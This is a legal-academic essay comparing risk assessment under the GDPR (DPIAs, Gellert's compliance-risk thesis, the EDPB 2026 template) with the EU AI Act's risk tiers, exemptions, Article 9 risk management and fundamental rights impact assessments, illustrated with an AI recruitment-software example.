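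Data subjects' rights raise a separate difficulty because, as Quelle says, they do not scale with risk. She mentions a commuter who asked a train operator for her travel data only to claim her fares back from her employer. The commuter faced no harm, but she had a right to the data. Compliance risk handles this case better than a direct assessment would, because it at least includes the possibility that the operator might not answer. But the consequences of not answering are small, so the score is low, and an operator short of money may assign nobody to the request. To prevent that, Gellert would have to say that the operator may use scores to decide which problems to fix first, but never whether to answer the request.

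Kloza and colleagues use "compliance risk" for the consequences a controller may face after a breach, such as fines, compensation and loss of reputation. They argue that the GDPR is not directly concerned with that risk, and that controllers should manage it in a separate process. Gellert uses the term for a risk whose consequences fall on data subjects. Still, a manager who reads "compliance risk" will probably think of the fine and so treat rights as business risks, a practice Gellert and van Dijk criticised in 2016.

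They also report a more fundamental objection, that treating risk to rights as only the chance of non-compliance goes "against both the wording and the role" of the concept. The wording supports the critics. Recital 75 lists discrimination, identity theft and financial loss among the possible results of processing, and Article 35 lists the assessment of risks to rights separately from the measures to demonstrate compliance. Gellert can reply that he includes these harms as consequences of a breach. But that leaves out harm that occurs without a breach, unless he reads fairness so broadly that every serious harm counts as one.

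Kloza and colleagues argue that a controller need only make reasonable efforts to identify risks, so it is not liable merely because its assessment missed something. Many of the GDPR's rules are stricter. A supermarket that processes data in the honest but mistaken belief that it has a legal ground still breaks the law. A low compliance-risk score therefore gives a controller less protection than it may expect.

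### The 2026 template

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national authorities that replaced the Article 29 Working Party in 2018, has since set out what it considers a complete assessment. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) separates several things that Gellert connects.

In the compliance part, the controller lists its measures for each principle and each right, discusses whether they are effective, and marks them as planned, partially implemented or implemented. In the next part, it describes the threats that the processing poses even when it works as designed, and then considers necessity and proportionality. The risk part adds accidents, malfunctions and unlawful events. The controller scores likelihood and severity only in this part, for the threats from both lists.

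This is a reason to think a controller should assess more than compliance risk. The rival chain would have to list its tool's penalty for career gaps as a threat arising from normal operation, and score it, even if its lawyers were satisfied that the tool was legal.

However, Gellert's chain of events fits well into the risk part of the template. The first company could enter "rejection with no human review" as an unlawful event and the lost interview as its impact on applicants' rights. To reduce the risk, it would choose from the same categories of measures that appear in the compliance part. So the template supports his claim that compliance and risk are deeply connected, but not his claim that the risk is itself a risk of non-compliance.

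The template also departs from simply multiplying likelihood by severity. According to a note in it, a risk may be unacceptable because its potential severity is very high, even if it is unlikely. A threat with a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 4 scores only 4 under the supermarket's house rule, but the chain could still have to abandon the tool or consult the authority.

None of this binds controllers. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) says they may use any method and need not use the template. Gellert's 2018 remark about method therefore looks shrewd, because two controllers can fill in the same form and reach different results. The Board adopted this version, 1.0, on 10 March 2026 for a consultation that closed on 9 June. National authorities were then to start adopting the template, either as their only standard or as a "meta-template" for their own forms.

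Pending amendments to the GDPR would go further. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the law itself provide for a common template and method, and that controllers report breaches to authorities only where a high risk is likely, within 96 hours instead of 72. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that this position would also extend deadlines and revise which breaches controllers must report. The EU institutions were still working on the changes on 23 November, according to Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026).

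## The AI Act's risk tiers, from the 2021 proposal to the 2026 amendments

In April 2021 the Commission proposed another risk-based law, the Artificial Intelligence Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, describes it as a hybrid of fundamental rights law and product safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and lifts. Most of its duties therefore fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties. In the recruitment example, the software supplier is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. Under the GDPR, the chain is the controller and is itself responsible for the processing.

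### The tiers and who does the sorting

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what they are for.

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited (Article 5) | Inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Providers may not market the system and deployers may not use it |
| High-risk (Article 6) | Safety components of products such as medical devices (Annex I); listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III) | The provider must manage risks, check its data, document the system and make human oversight possible |
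| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbots, deepfakes | Providers or deployers must disclose that AI is involved |
| The rest | Spam filters, most video games | No special requirements, only voluntary codes |

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, count three levels of risk because they do not treat the transparency duties as a separate level. Those duties can also apply to high-risk systems. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also disclose that it is a machine.

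Under the AI Act, the legislator has done most of the sorting by risk in advance. Annex III covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so the chain does not have to work out whether ranking applicants is dangerous in general. Under the GDPR, the chain must judge for itself whether its processing is likely to result in a high risk. Dunn and De Gregorio, in *The Ambiguous Risk-Based Approach of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, call the GDPR's method bottom-up and the proposed Act's method top-down. They place the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, between the two.

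Carey instead contrasts the GDPR, where risk affects what a controller has to do, with the AI Act, where risk determines which systems come under scrutiny at all. A controller that underrates a risk must still follow the GDPR's principles, but a provider whose system falls outside the AI Act's categories has almost no duties under that Act.

"Top-down" does not quite describe every provision, however. Article 5 bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, so somebody has to estimate that likelihood. The ban on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, also requires judgement. The supplier of an ordinary image generator breaks this ban if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and adequate safeguards are missing.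 The supplier will usually be the first to judge both points.

### Gellert's question

Gellert (2021) compared the GDPR and the AI Act while the Act was still a proposal, in *The role of the risk-based approach in the General data protection Regulation*, whose title ends with the question "Business as usual?". Gasiola and colleagues cite the article for the points that the Act uses risk to define which rules apply and that measuring the value of a fundamental right is arguably a contradiction in itself. The latter is close to the doubt Gellert had raised with van Dijk and Rommetveit in 2016.

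The adopted law needs a new comparison because Parliament and Council changed many of the relevant provisions. Of the four discussed below, the 2021 proposal contained only the duty to manage risks in Article 9. It did not define risk, had no exemption for listed uses and did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). What Gellert's earlier ideas imply for these three provisions must be inferred.

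### Probability, severity and harm

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The 2026 amendments did not change this definition, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It is more than the GDPR offers, but Gasiola and colleagues find that each component can be read in several ways.

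The probability of harm depends on how the event is defined. Suppose software that ranks job applicants unfairly rejects 1 in 500, and a chain using it receives 10,000 applications a year. The probability of harm is 0.2% for each application, but the probability that at least one person is harmed during the year is 1 − 0.998^10,000, which is practically 1. The chain should expect about 20 unfair rejections a year. A supplier that wants a low risk score will prefer the figure for each application.

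Suppliers can also exploit missing data. If a supplier tests 300 applications and finds no unfair rejections, it can estimate their probability at zero. But the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, because at that rate a test of 300 would still find none about 5% of the time. Over 10,000 applications, a 1% rate would mean about 100 unfair rejections. Gasiola and colleagues warn that the zero estimate rewards suppliers for testing less, and they call such exploitation of the definition "risk hacking".

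The word "combination" is the hardest of the three. The most familiar reading is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each harmful event by its severity and adds up the results:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

This can give a catastrophic but improbable event a low score. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach instead. Article 5 restricts live facial recognition by the police in public places because of how severely it interferes with rights, without requiring an estimate of probability. Annex III lists uses with severe effects, and probability is considered later, when a provider claims an exemption. The data protection authorities' 2026 template for impact assessments reflects a similar idea in its note on unlikely but very severe risks.

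They conclude that rights and quantification are compatible, and that assessors can at least rank interferences from mild to severe. This answers only part of Gellert's objection. A ranking doesn't show how much worse one interference is than another, which assessors need to know to multiply severity by likelihood. For example, a risk with a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 3 scores 9, while one with a likelihood of 1 and the top severity of 4 scores 4. If the assessor labels the top grade 10 instead of 4, the order of severity stays the same, but the second risk now scores 10, higher than the first. Severity-first assessment avoids most of this problem, though someone still has to decide where "severe" begins.

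The AI Act's definition of risk also treats harm as the event, whereas Gellert's compliance-risk thesis treats harm as the consequence of failing to comply with the law. His thesis therefore seems to fit the AI Act less well than the GDPR, the only law he developed it for.

Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who also belongs to LSTS, raises a more basic problem. She argues that a violation of a right needs no proof of harm. An applicant might come 400th out of 500, partly because the software deducts points for foreign surnames. Without the deduction she would have come 350th, and the chain still would not have interviewed her. The software has discriminated against her, but an assessor who counts only lost interviews as harm will find none. If the discrimination itself is treated as the harm, rating its severity requires a legal judgement, a point made in the 2016 critique about risks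 to rights generally.

The Act's definition of a serious incident, which providers of high-risk systems must report, is closer to Hildebrandt's view. For health, property or the environment, a serious incident means a death or "serious harm". For fundamental rights, it is enough that the system leads to an infringement of the laws that protect them. So the supplier may well have to report the surname deduction even if nobody lost an interview because of it.

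### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider itself judges whether its system meets this condition, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess.

The exemption does not cover the ranking tools in the recruitment example, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and ranking applicants by their CVs is profiling. A simpler product is harder to classify. Suppose the software only checks whether each warehouse applicant has a forklift licence and moves those without one to a separate folder. The supplier could reasonably call this a narrow procedural task, but if recruiters never open the folder, the software has in effect rejected everyone in it, including people whose licence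 it failed to recognise.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, keeps the exemption. The supplier must still document its assessment before selling the product, and must still enter the product in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the assessment. But the database entry no longer has to include a short summary of why the supplier thinks its product is not high-risk, so a rejected applicant or a journalist looking into the software can see that the supplier claimed an exemption, but not why.

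Van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit warned in 2016 that a controller's low risk score for its own plans could look like proof of safety. They were writing about DPIAs, so applying the warning to Article 6(3) is an inference. The incentive to find a low risk is, if anything, stronger under Article 6(3), because a provider that finds no significant risk avoids all the high-risk requirements, whereas a controller that finds no high risk avoids only a DPIA.

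### "Acceptable" risk in Article 9

The supplier of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The supplier must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must first try to remove or reduce a risk through design, then add controls for what is left, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

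The rival chain's software marked people down for gaps in employment. Suppose its supplier tests it on equally qualified applicants and finds that 10% of the men but only 8% of the women get an interview. The supplier removes the penalty and tests again, and the figures become 9.5% and 9%. It could close the remaining gap by ignoring length of experience, but the ranking would then be less useful to employers. Article 9 sets no threshold for deciding whether a gap of half a percentage point is acceptable.

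The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks by design "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) called the proposal's approach to acceptability unworkable. The adopted version requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible". This means they don't have to do the impossible, but a provider can technically remove nearly any variable from a ranking, so feasibility alone doesn't determine when it may stop reducing risks.

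The phrase "is judged to be acceptable" also does not specify who judges. For recruitment software, the provider checks its own conformity with the Act. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside body. A recital encourages providers to involve external stakeholders "when relevant", but job applicants have no right to take part. The 2016 proposal to let affected people contest the estimates beforehand would change this considerably, though again it was designed for DPIAs.

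The Act improves on the GDPR in one respect. Gellert doubted in his 2020 book that controllers are always best placed to assess their own processing, and a supermarket chain that buys ranking software can seldom examine how it works. The supplier can, and the Act requires it to give the chain information that the chain then uses in its own DPIA. However, the supplier doesn't see how recruiters behave in a particular branch, so only the chain can notice if they accept every ranking without checking it.

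### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires the deployer to assess certain high-risk systems before first using them. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harm they may suffer, and how humans will oversee the system. It must also describe what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then notify the authority of the results.

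This has roots in data protection. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) describes data protection law as an early example of procedural checks on risk, covering each stage from data collection to erasure.

But the supermarket chain does not have to carry out a FRIA. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses the same software to hire nurses must carry one out. The supermarket's applicants face much the same danger, but they have to rely on the chain's DPIA under the GDPR.

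This matters for the dispute over compliance risk because, if the chain uses its DPIA only to estimate how likely it is to breach the GDPR, no FRIA will cover what the DPIA missed. Gellert's fuller version, which includes the consequences for people's rights, would work better, as long as the chain takes those consequences seriously.

In 2026, the European Parliament and Council made it easier for deployers that must carry out both a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to reuse the DPIA in the FRIA. The original Article 27 provided that the FRIA would "complement" an existing DPIA. Deployers may now refer to the relevant sections of their DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The AI Office, part of the Commission, must develop a questionnaire that allows for this, possibly with an automated tool.

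The hospital will save some work because its staff won't have to describe the same software twice, but it also becomes easier to copy a weak assessment. Article 27 requires the assessment to identify specific risks of harm, such as the ranking putting older nurses at a disadvantage, and a section confirming that the privacy notice is complete doesn't identify such risks. The authorities' template for DPIAs may help because it separates compliance measures from risks to people. The hospital could reuse the risk part and leave most of the compliance part in the DPIA.

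### Not risk-based enough, or not rights-based enough

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) argues that risk-based regulation is the right approach to AI but that the Act doesn't really follow it. He objects that the Act does not weigh risks against benefits, and that its categories rest on little evidence and are too closed. The June 2024 version of the paper acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, which have an interest in lighter rules. His arguments should still be judged on their merits.

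The point about closed categories is strong. Annex III lists recruitment but not software that screens tenants for private landlords, unless the software assesses their creditworthiness. Yet being refused a home can be as serious as being refused an interview. The Commission may add uses to the annex only within the fields already there, and only if they pose at least as much risk as the existing entries.

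Gasiola and colleagues read the Act differently on benefits. In their view, it first weighs the harm to rights against the system's purpose, then the remaining risk against the burden of regulation. The ban on emotion recognition at work supports their reading, because its exception for medical and safety purposes shows that a good enough purpose can move the same technology to a lower tier. Their two steps resemble the two balancing tests Gellert described in 2016, though here the legislator does most of the balancing and the second step counts the costs to companies. Ebers's complaint is stronger for Article 9, which does not expressly allow the supplier to weigh the usefulness of its ranking against the remaining risk.

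The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* calls this category inconsistent with a risk-based approach. Carey agrees that it abandons proportionality, because it only distinguishes models that pose "systemic risk" from those that do not.

Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights organisation Access Now, criticises the Act in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, published by the *UCLA Law Review*. He argues that moving away from the GDPR's "rights-based" model undermines the Act's ability to protect human rights.

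The objection fits the supermarket's applicants fairly well. Under the GDPR, they can ask to see their data whatever the risk. Most of the AI Act consists of duties the supplier owes to the authorities, which depend on the risk tier. The contrast is not complete, since the Act lets people complain to an authority and, for many high-risk uses, ask the deployer to explain a decision that significantly affects them. The GDPR also remains in force alongside the Act. Gellert's work suggests that Leufer's starting point is too simple, because the GDPR itself contains a good deal of risk management.

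### The law in December 2026

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and a year later to the products in Annex I, but the European Parliament and Council postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Accounts of its adoption date differ, probably because Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June.

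The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. For the supplier with the half-point gap between men and women, a standard might specify how to test for such differences and how to decide which are tolerable. In October 2026 most of these standards were still unfinished. If they settle such questions, standardisation committees will have made part of the judgement that Article 9 leaves open, and Gellert's earlier question of who sets the standard will apply to them too.

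A high-risk system already on sale before its new compliance date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption for systems already on sale also covers further copies of the same model. A supplier that lawfully starts selling ranking software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to supermarkets in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Job applicants at those supermarkets would still depend mainly on equality law and the GDPR, including the chain's own DPIA.
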